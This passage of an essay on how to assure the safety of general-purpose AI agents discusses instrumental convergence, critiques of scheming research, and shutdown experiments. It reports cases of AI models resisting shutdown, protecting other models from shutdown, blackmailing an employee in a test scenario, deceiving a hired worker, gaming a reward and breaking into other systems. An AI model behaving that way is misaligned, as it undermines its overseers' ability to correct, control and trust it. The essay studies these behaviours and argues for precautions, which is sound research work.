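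Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls examining a company's claim for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company argued that its software could be used in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years without a failure at one site would only show that the failure rate was below 3/50, or 6% a year. A hundred such sites would lower the limit to 0.06%, provided that the new reactors used the same software in the same way.

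Even for narrow AI, a safety record long enough to prove that the risk is low is hard to obtain. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock therefore conclude in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that test-driving alone cannot prove such cars safe. AI developers replace their models far more often than every twelve years, and each replacement makes the earlier record less relevant.

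The most relevant record is that of general-purpose agents themselves. It contains no catastrophe, but it is short and already includes several break-ins.

### Tests for a known setting

Engineers can rely on tests of a narrow system because they know roughly the conditions in which people will use it. They describe those conditions in an operational design domain, a term from self-driving car development. A car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, and a car that drives safely there may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) hold that every safety case should describe the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate.

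Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that general-purpose models have no such domain. She calls evaluating their safety "intractable" because people can use them for so many purposes.

A hypothetical example shows how much more testing a general-purpose system can need than a narrow one. A hospital wants its X-ray-reading system to make dangerous errors less than 0.1% of the time for every combination of 3 machines, 4 age groups and 10 diseases. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 tests without a dangerous error for each of the 120 combinations, or 360,000 tests. A general-purpose agent that does 1,000 kinds of task, using any 2 of 50 tools for each, has 1,225,000 combinations. To meet the same standard, its developer would need about 3.7 billion tests, and these would cover only the tasks that someone had thought to list.

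Khlaaf proposes assessing a model separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design rather than a vehicle for all purposes. Separate assessments make sense for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes, but they are less helpful for research, because a developer trains a model before anyone has decided on all its uses. However, the developer can define a domain for each experiment, listing the computers and tools the model may use, how long it may run and who will supervise it.

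Khlaaf also explains why other safety methods transfer badly. A fault tree for a reactor depends on measured failure rates, such as how often a pump breaks down. Software fails because its design handles some situation wrongly, not because it wears out, so it may work for years and then fail every time that situation arises. This weakens calculations that treat an agent's escape as a chance event with a probability of, for example, 10%, because an agent that finds a flaw once may be able to exploit it on every later attempt.

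Software engineers usually respond by inspecting the design, and sometimes they can prove mathematically that a program does what it should. But the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. That is also true of a narrow system that learns from data, such as the X-ray reader, but its makers can partly compensate by testing it thoroughly within a small domain, which the makers of a general-purpose model cannot do.

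### Deep Blue's moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue's programmers could not have stored a good move for every position. There are far too many positions, and a machine that played only moves its programmers had thought of would have been no better at chess than they were.

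Deep Blue's programmers made it calculate the consequences of possible moves and choose the ones that seemed most likely to lead to a win. They could not foresee how it would respond to a particular attack on its king, but they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

Most engineers know more about what their machines will do than developers of general-purpose AI do. A toaster's designer works out how the heat will affect a slice of bread. If someone puts cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire, because the designer did not plan for it. Reactor engineers list events such as a stuck valve and try to make each one harmless.

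Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that this approach fails for a system that acts across thousands of situations, including some that no human has encountered. Its designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring that nothing the system does harms people. Since they could not check every action in advance, they would have to verify what the system was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this position is awkward, and compare it to that of an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but promises that it is very safe.

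Deep Blue's unpredictability was harmless because the program could only make chess moves. An agent that can write code and use the internet has a much wider choice of actions, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Today's developers also know less about their systems' aims than Deep Blue's programmers did. Those programmers wrote the formula the machine used to judge positions. Developers of a language model train it on examples and rewards, then try to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. They can neither predict its individual actions nor read its aim from the code, which makes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's remedy much harder to apply.

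Testing individual cases is still worthwhile, because a model that behaves well in thousands of varied situations will probably behave well in similar ones. But the tests provide much less assurance about situations unlike those tested, which are the ones a general-purpose system is most likely to meet.

### Limits on tools and permissions

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to predict an agent's behaviour if it limits what the agent can do. Suppose a shop uses a general-purpose model to answer customers. The model can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50, and the shop's computers block any refunds after the first 200 each day. Whatever the model does, it cannot refund more than $10,000 a day.

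This is a bounding calculation, like the one physicists made for the atmosphere, and it requires no knowledge of the model's aims. The restrictions give a general-purpose model something close to an operational design domain. A separate program can check each refund before it goes through, and engineers can test that program thoroughly because it has only one task.

For many products this is a good answer. It also means a shop's AI assistant and an agent with open internet access should face different rules, even if both use the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on similar controls when they argue that AI is a normal technology.

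The answer is less convincing for research, where developers often give a model wide access to find out what it can do. Restrictions also work only if the computers enforce what the developer intended. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they still had a way out. Even a model without tools can influence people through its answers, for instance by persuading them to do something harmful.

If an engineer accidentally connected a chess program to the internet, nothing would happen, because the program can't do anything there. A capable general-purpose agent might be able to use whatever access it gained, so its developer depends much more on restricting that access, and on the agent behaving well if the restrictions fail.

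### One success as a first step

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) criticises people who overestimate AI because of a narrow success. Her examples of systems that were presented as a step towards something much larger are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. She considers it a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any progress on one task brings machines closer to general intelligence.

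The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Mitchell sees the main obstacle as common sense, the basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people that humans use without noticing. Walking down a crowded pavement requires much more common sense than playing chess, although people find chess harder. A machine can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons, by using statistical patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. By 2021, programs had beaten humans on tests of "reading comprehension", but Mitchell argued that those tests measured only a very limited version of the skill.

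Earlier predictions about AI give good reason for scepticism. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Several car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020.

Since Mitchell wrote her paper, general-purpose systems have improved enough to weaken one of her examples. Language models can now complete many long, complicated tasks without human supervision, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) notes that only three years earlier the company was saying its models were good at grade-school mathematics.

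GPT-3 now looks like a real step towards general-purpose AI. It could attempt many kinds of task, and developers improved on it largely by training larger models of the same type on more data. Making Deep Blue bigger would not have enabled it to write computer programs. Mitchell's warning is therefore strongest where a success depends on methods that work for only one task.

Mitchell remains sceptical. She told Riley (2026), in the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was surprised by how fast AI had taken off. She agreed that human intelligence is less general than people suppose, but did not think language models could yet build the models of the world that people use to cope with new situations. She also argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*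 (2026).

Without such measurements, it is hard to interpret claims about how close general intelligence is. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there". A percentage suggests that the remaining work will resemble the work already done, the assumption that Mitchell rejects.

Some academics think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. A commentary in *Nature* argued that language models are generally intelligent because, unlike a chess program, they perform well across many fields. Salvaggio (2026) disputes the commentary in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good results on individual tasks are not enough. They also want to see reliable performance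 in unfamiliar situations.

Setting a standard for research does not require resolving this dispute. OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company's computers whether or not they had common sense. Developers can test for that ability directly, and the results are a better guide to the protection a system needs than a judgement about its general intelligence.

### When a narrow case is evidence

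Some lessons from narrow AI do apply to general-purpose systems. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. They wanted the program to win races but rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing a score in a way their developers did not want.

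A narrow case is good evidence about a general-purpose system if the two match in three respects:

- **Mechanism.** The same cause produces the behaviour in both systems.
- **Conditions.** The systems face similar tasks and surroundings.
- **Freedom to act.** They have similar tools and permissions, and similar skill in using them.

| Evidence | Proposed conclusion | Mechanism | Conditions | Freedom to act | How good is the evidence? |
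|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs have never caused a disaster | Research agents are safe | Different | Different | Much less | Very weak |
| Deep Blue beat the world champion | Machines will soon do most human work | Different | Different | Much less | Very weak |
| The boat program collected points without finishing the race | Agents may exploit badly designed tests | Same | Partly similar | Much less | Good for the behaviour, weak for how much harm it could do |
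| A chat model without tools did no harm at 1,000 companies | The same model is safe with internet access | Partly the same | Different | Less | Weak |

Evidence of failure carries over from narrow to general-purpose AI more easily than evidence of safety does. The boat program shows that a badly chosen reward can produce unwanted behaviour, and giving a system more freedom does not remove that cause. But if a system has been harmless under tight restrictions, the restrictions may be the only reason. A record of safety is more useful when restrictions are added rather than removed. If an agent has done no harm in many trials with internet access, it will probably be at least as safe doing the same work without it.

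Ordinary software assurance also applies to general-purpose models, because they run on ordinary computers. Khlaaf cites a case where a coding error in the software supporting an AI system caused uncontrolled acceleration. Checking code, restricting access and repairing known flaws can prevent such errors regardless of what the model can do. Anthropic's misconfigured tests were a similarly ordinary failure.

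Incident reporting is useful for both narrow and general-purpose AI, but reports on general-purpose systems need more detail. If a model deletes files, for example, the report should also describe the model's task, its tools and permissions, and the reward or instruction that led to the deletion, so that other developers can judge whether their own systems might do the same.

Developers can apply the same test when they plan experiments. If they change the model, the task and the permissions all at once, they can learn little about the next run from 1,000 harmless earlier ones. If they only add one tool, much of the earlier evidence still applies, and they can concentrate on what the new tool makes possible.

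## How reasoning from human minds misleads

Some people judge general-purpose AI by the human mind, the only general intelligence they know well. This can lead to anthropomorphism, which means attributing, without enough evidence, human traits to something that is not human. They may fear a machine too much because they imagine it has human ambition, or trust it too much because they imagine it has human kindness.

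### Why people expect human-like machines

Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI safety, traces this habit to the way people predict one another. Someone who wonders how a colleague will take bad news can imagine receiving it herself. This works because evolution has made human brains very alike. Suppose a complex mental ability needed ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the ability would rarely help anyone and evolution could hardly favour it. Complex abilities evolve only when nearly everyone already has most of the genes they depend on. People therefore share the same basic emotions, and they rarely notice how much they rely on this when they predict each other.

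Reasoning from human minds fails for a mind with a different origin. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently didn't consider whether an alien would. Bostrom adds that a real alien might share some of our motives, because it would have evolved to find food and avoid injury, but an AI system need not care about either.

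Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that a powerful AI system will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect it to. Likewise, anyone who predicts that such a system will cure every disease or kill everyone has to explain why it would pursue that outcome.

### Do the warnings assume a human drive?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that many warnings about AI project the human urge to dominate onto machines. In their view, people have this urge because they evolved as social animals that compete with each other. Intelligence alone does not produce it, they argue, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have no wish to rule.

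Bostrom argues that some things are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to seek them whatever it ultimately wanted. He calls this instrumental convergence, and his examples include resources, better technology and the agent's own continued operation. Films about vengeful robots can fairly be criticized for giving machines human urges, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on such urges.

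Suppose an AI agent has to deliver a report on Friday. If it keeps running, the report has a 90% chance of arriving on time. If someone switches it off on Wednesday, the chance falls to 20%, because the staff would have to write the report themselves. The agent has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence, because doing so raises the chance of on-time delivery by 70 percentage points. If a second agent could do the job equally well, the first would no longer have that reason, whereas a person who wanted to live would still object to being killed.

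Similarly, even a modest goal could lead an agent to gather a great deal of money and computing power, because both help with most tasks. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Unless further checks had some downside for the agent, it would have no reason to stop.

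Bostrom avoids calling these tendencies "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He notes that most people file a tax return because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

Bostrom's argument answers the charge that fear of AI must rest on attributing a human urge to dominate to machines, but it does not show that any particular system is dangerous. It applies only to an agent that has a goal extending into the future and enough foresight to see what would help achieve it. The agent must also gain more from acquiring resources than it loses by doing so, and nothing else in its goals or instructions may outweigh that benefit. LeCun and Pinker can still reasonably doubt that developers will build such systems.

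In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts part of the argument. He uses decision theory to work out what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds some biases, including one towards preserving its present desires, as Bostrom expected. But he does not think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Critics reply that his models leave out the most important kind of choice, in which an agent first improves its position and uses the advantage later. Developers also train systems to finish long tasks for people rather than selecting goals at random, and many of those tasks are easier if the system keeps running and has more computing power.

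Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was writing about language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Bostrom did allow that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and a language model is a partial case of this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that human writing is full of schemes to deceive people and gain power, and that models could copy them. A model might therefore behave like an ambitious human even if nobody gave it ambition. It might equally copy human decency. Learning from human writing makes human-like behaviour more likely than Yudkowsky's alien would suggest, but we cannot tell from this which humans a model will resemble.

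### Intelligence without decency

Some people find AI reassuring because they associate intelligence with wisdom. A reader of Muehlhauser's dialogue with Pei Wang observed that some humans are already far more intelligent than the rest of us, and that we generally don't fear them. He expected such people to have reached a higher stage of moral development.

But very intelligent people have the same emotions as everyone else. They also depend on other people for food, company and protection, and none of them is strong enough to overpower a whole society. Another reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with significantly superhuman power. There are few reasons in history to be confident that such a person would be safe.

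Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could be brilliant at all three and want only to calculate the digits of pi. He therefore thinks we cannot simply assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent, humble or curious about science.

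The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Developers try hard to train their models to be helpful and honest. That training, together with good behaviour in varied tests, is some evidence that a model has these traits. The model's intelligence is not further evidence, and it may weaken the evidence from tests if more capable models are better at recognising them.

### Raising a machine like a child

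Wang's comparison between training an AI system and educating a child is more careful than the belief that intelligence brings decency. He calls intelligence "morally neutral" and says that a machine's body, first motives and experiences need not be human-like. He argues that nobody should expect engineers to design an AI system that is certain to be safe, just as nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal.

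Training an AI system is like raising a child in that the result depends partly on experience, and the teachers will make mistakes. But the analogy obscures how much parents rely on a child's nature. Most children become attached to the people who care for them, feel distress when others suffer and want approval. A parent who tells a child not to hit her brother can build on all of this. A developer who gives a model a low score for a harmful answer cannot assume that the model has anything similar. The model may learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid answers that the scoring system detects as harmful.

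Children are also weak for many years. A four-year-old in a rage can break a plate. By the time he is strong enough to do serious damage, his parents have had more than a decade to teach him and notice problems. An AI agent, by contrast, may be expert at breaking into computers from its first day of use, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once.

In other respects, developers have an advantage over parents. They can examine a model's internal workings, restore an earlier version and repeat the same lesson with one detail changed. Parents cannot raise the same child many times to find out which upbringing works best. Wang doubts that this gives developers full control, because they cannot determine everything a system will experience once it is in use.

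Even if training an AI system is like bringing up a child, that doesn't support relaxed rules. As one reader of the dialogue objected, people are often bad at raising children, and many children grow up to do harm. Besides good parenting, societies rely on locks, police and age limits, and they don't let children work in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If the analogy holds, developers should give an AI system power gradually and keep the means to take that power away.

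### The apes who seemed to talk

Scientists can make the same mistake as the public when they badly want to find a human trait. In the 1960s the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. They raised her much like a child, with clothes and toys, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water" and "bird", which many people took as proof that she could combine words to describe something new. A gorilla called Koko later learned more than 1,000 signs, and by 1978 many researchers believed that apes were close to mastering language.

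Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm this with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike earlier researchers, he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analysed them statistically. Terrace found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it only repeated a few requests for an orange in no grammatical order. Nim had probably learned that if he kept signing, he would eventually get food. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

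Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They make four criticisms of the research so far.

- **Too many anecdotes.** One famous report described how GPT-4 hired a freelance worker online and deceived that person. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.
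- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions.
- **Weak theory.** Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals without saying in advance which response would count as scheming. If a model must finish a task and also shut down, its hesitation sounds sinister. If the model had orders to recommend one dessert and information that another was better, the same hesitation would worry nobody.
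- **Unjustified mental language.** Researchers have written that a model "knows" it is being tested when it has only sorted transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations. A program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not thereby know whether its own computer is indoors.

The comparison with apes is limited because AI models' abilities grow within months, while chimpanzees' abilities change little from one generation to the next. A weak result about an AI model may therefore be out of date before anyone can repeat the experiment properly. Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers must sometimes publish early, but think the field has emphasized speed too much.

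They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. They are right that the stakes shouldn't change what researchers believe. If the evidence supports a 10% chance that a model has a lasting tendency to deceive, the estimate should stay at 10% however severe the possible damage. But a laboratory can report that estimate and still isolate the model, since even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution.

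### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on four of the criticized studies, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of its first three points. He thinks the importance of controls depends on which of three purposes a study serves.

| Purpose | Question | How much controls matter |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | How likely is the model to misbehave in practice? | They are essential, because researchers can easily produce almost any behaviour by instructing the model to show it |
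| Capability | Could the model do this if it tried? | They help, but one sufficiently sophisticated success may be enough |
| Red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures | Does the model ever break its developer's rules? | They matter less, because a single clear failure disproves the claim that it never does |

This defence works well for the study in which Hubinger's colleagues built a fictional company and found that models would sometimes blackmail an employee. Summerfield and colleagues complained that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and so told us little about ordinary use. Hubinger answers that the study was a search for failures, and that his colleagues had said prominently that the situation was artificial. But a search for failures can't show how often they happen in ordinary use. If a model commits blackmail in 50 of 100 trials of a scenario designed to provoke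 it, we can't infer that it will do so in half of all offices, or that it will do so in any office at all.

Hubinger rejects the criticism of mental language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Hubinger accepts the comparison but thinks it supports using mental language. People who use a chat model mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to play. If that character behaves as though it has beliefs and desires, he thinks it is natural to describe them, even if the underlying model has none. He adds that avoiding such words would make papers much harder for the public to understand, with almost no scientific benefit.

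Deception is hard to define without mental terms. A person who gives wrong directions by mistake has not deceived anyone. It is deception only if the person believed something else. Summerfield and colleagues use the same definition, and they ask researchers to show that a model has the correct information internally before saying it deceived someone. That seems a reasonable condition.

The actor comparison leaves out the most important difference for safety, which is that an AI agent can do real harm while playing a role. An actor who plays a burglar opens a stage safe, but an AI agent that plays one while connected to the internet could break into a real company. It matters whether the character appears reliably. Someone who says that an assistant "wants" to please its users is predicting that it will behave that way tomorrow, with other users and other tasks. The word is useful shorthand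 if that prediction holds, but misleading if the assistant's behaviour changes with every small change in wording.

### The opposite error

After too many people have attributed human traits to animals or machines, scientists may start to deny traits that are really there. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how this happened in animal research. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds by tapping out the answers to sums. Investigators found that he was reading his questioner's expressions and posture. Such embarrassments helped the rise of behaviourism, a movement in psychology whose leaders refused to explain behaviour by thoughts or feelings.

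Caution made researchers overlook animals' real abilities. When Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites in 1960, many scientists were sceptical because they believed that only humans used tools. Gibbons had also ignored tools that scientists laid on the ground in tests. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up from a flat surface. Once researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirror tests because the mirrors were too small.

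Clever Hans couldn't add, but he could detect tiny movements that his questioners did not know they were making, an ability his critics could easily have overlooked. A developer who showed that a model had passed a safety test without "really understanding" it could make a similar mistake. The model might have no understanding in the human sense and still be very good at detecting signs that it was being tested, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the result.

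People have already made similar mistakes with language models. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that such programs might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk. Readers tried it and found that ChatGPT could interpret the sentence correctly. GPT-3 often failed at mathematical word problems, but did better when users added the words "Let's think step by step". Anyone who had tested it only without those words would have underestimated it, as the scientists underestimated the gibbons when they put the tools on the ground.

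In a laboratory, underestimating a model's abilities can be more dangerous than overestimating them. Researchers who wrongly believe that a model can plan an attack waste money on protection, but if they wrongly believe that it can't, they may give it access it can misuse. A laboratory should therefore search hard for the conditions in which a model performs best before concluding that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

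Another form of denial is to expect AI to fail only as simple machines do. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects two pictures of AI, one in which it hates us and one in which it merely misunderstands its instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI system to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. Rejecting the first two pictures is sensible, but it is not evidence that AI will be indifferent. That is also a claim about motives, and it needs the same support as a claim that AI will be hateful or kind.

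### Do human-like descriptions change people's fears?

Critics of mental language would have another reason to avoid it if it made readers much more afraid of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Half of these readers saw human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how models "think", and the other half read the same facts without it. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

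Human-like language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the data for both kinds of technology, 12 of 13 measures favoured no effect, including the one on whether people might lose control of AI. The remaining measure, on how well AI could do a teacher's job, was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the drop in confidence was strong, because the answers were about 37 times as likely if views had shifted as if they had not. So a single reading session can change some opinions about AI, and content seems to matter more than wording.

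The result on loss of control was inconclusive for language models alone, and even the catastrophe articles did not clearly change people's answers on that subject. The experiment may have been too weak to detect changes in this belief. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of reading.

Designing a chatbot to seem human may affect people differently from describing it as human-like. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of chatbots that help people make decisions, cites earlier research in which human-like features made some people see more risk and others less. This fits the idea that anthropomorphism can both frighten and reassure people.

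None of these studies tested the effect on researchers, who decide what to measure and how to protect an experiment. A phrase like "the model wanted to escape" can lead them to end an investigation too early, because it sounds like an explanation.

### "The model wanted to avoid shutdown"

A laboratory can guard against this by turning a claim about what a model wants into a prediction. Suppose researchers give a model a series of maths problems and tell it partway through that its computer is about to shut down. In some trials the model interferes with the shutdown, and someone reports that it wanted to avoid being shut down. The researchers might turn that report into the prediction that the model will interfere with a shutdown more often than with other interruptions, even when it has no work left to finish.

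The prediction could be false even though the model did interfere, because there are several other possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | If the shutdown comes after the work is done | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|
| The model values its own survival | It may still interfere | It may still interfere |
| It is trying to finish its task | It has no reason to interfere | It complies, unless the task outweighs the instruction |
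| It cannot tell which instruction has priority | It complies | It complies |
| It treats the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle or story | It depends on how the model reads the story | It probably complies, if the instruction seems to be one of the rules |
| It makes random mistakes | It sometimes interferes | It sometimes interferes |

The most useful observation is how the model responds to a shutdown after it has finished its work. A survival drive would still give it a reason to interfere, but the goal of finishing the task would not.

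Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an experiment of this kind on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it went straight ahead with the shutdown, without even looking around first. With no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 trials. When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even if they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time without the clearer instructions when the shutdown came after the work. Two OpenAI models also complied every time in 500 trials of each of these last conditions.

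These results are strong evidence against a strong survival drive in that experiment. They don't rule out a weak one, because after 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In many of the trials where Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge, so it might behave differently if the threat seemed real.

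Other experiments have been less reassuring. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that resistance varied widely between models and depended strongly on the wording and placement of instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which one model interfered with the shutdown of another in nearly every trial if the two had previously worked well together. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that her team had not stressed the importance of completing any task. The models might have been imitating human loyalty from their training data rather than secretly scheming, as Fortune's headline has it. Researchers could test whether the first model was loyal to other AI systems by replacing the second with an ordinary program that had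 been equally helpful. If the first model protected that program just as often, such loyalty would be a poor explanation.

Google DeepMind's researchers see their result as evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions more than of a model with its own agenda. Some readers of their report found this less reassuring, and argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its maths is already doing what Bostrom predicted, because it treats staying on as a means to its goal. Clear instructions may prevent this in one experiment, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut that a more capable model might find.

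The explanation determines how to fix the model. If the instructions were unclear, developers can rewrite them and test the new wording on unfamiliar tasks. If the model puts its task ahead of an order to stop, they need to change how they reward it. If it values its own survival, they may have to abandon the training method.

A cautious laboratory can protect itself before its experiments give an answer. It can put the shutdown control on a separate system that the model cannot reach, and have staff test the control regularly. It can withhold longer tasks and wider access until the experiments are complete, and decide in advance which result would stop the work. For instance, if the model interfered with a shutdown even once after finishing its task, the laboratory could halt all runs of that model until it had repeated the trial and found the cause.

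## What working with critics reveals

Researchers who test their own explanation of a model's behaviour can easily overlook explanations they don't believe. A team convinced that its model resisted shutdown because it misread an instruction may never repeat the trial after the model has finished its task. A critic who suspects a survival drive would ask for that trial first.

### Debate, review and joint work

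In a debate, each side tries to persuade an audience, so neither gains much by admitting a weak point. Public criticism can also help people who have no interest in improving the work. After the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks used the paper to argue that the tests were designed to produce headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

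An outside review, such as METR's after the Hugging Face breach, can uncover serious flaws without anyone having to say what would change their mind. Adversarial collaboration requires both sides to say so. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method because he disliked the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals. In 2001 he published a protocol with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a well-known error, in which people judge a politically active woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description. Mellers acted as a neutral arbiter. Their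 protocol has eight steps:

1. Before publishing a critique, propose joint research. If the disagreement is deep, ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter records these predictions.
3. If the dispute involves unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the first study.
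4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another.
5. Publish one article together, with separate discussions of an agreed length if disagreements remain.
6. Let the arbiter control the data, and publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the deciding vote on where to publish.

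Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end, as is common, and each wrote his own conclusion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method on whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds.

A test that everyone accepts may also miss the point of the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that searching for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral questions. For example, people who disagree about AI catastrophe could easily agree to test a model's mathematical ability but learn nothing about the danger.

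A less demanding exercise tests only whether opponents understand each other. In an "anti-debate" on AI regulation organised by the broadcaster Liv Boeree, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball first argued in the usual way. Then each had to make the best case for the other's view, argue against his own, and look for a solution neither had proposed.

### Muehlhauser and Wang

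Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang's letters of April 2012 brought out assumptions that neither had stated at the start, even though they had no arbiter and ran no experiment. Muehlhauser opened with six statements that he and another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, had already agreed on, including that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive this century and that it might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to us. Wang accepted all six, depending on what "AGI" meant, and the two soon disagreed about the meaning of the word.

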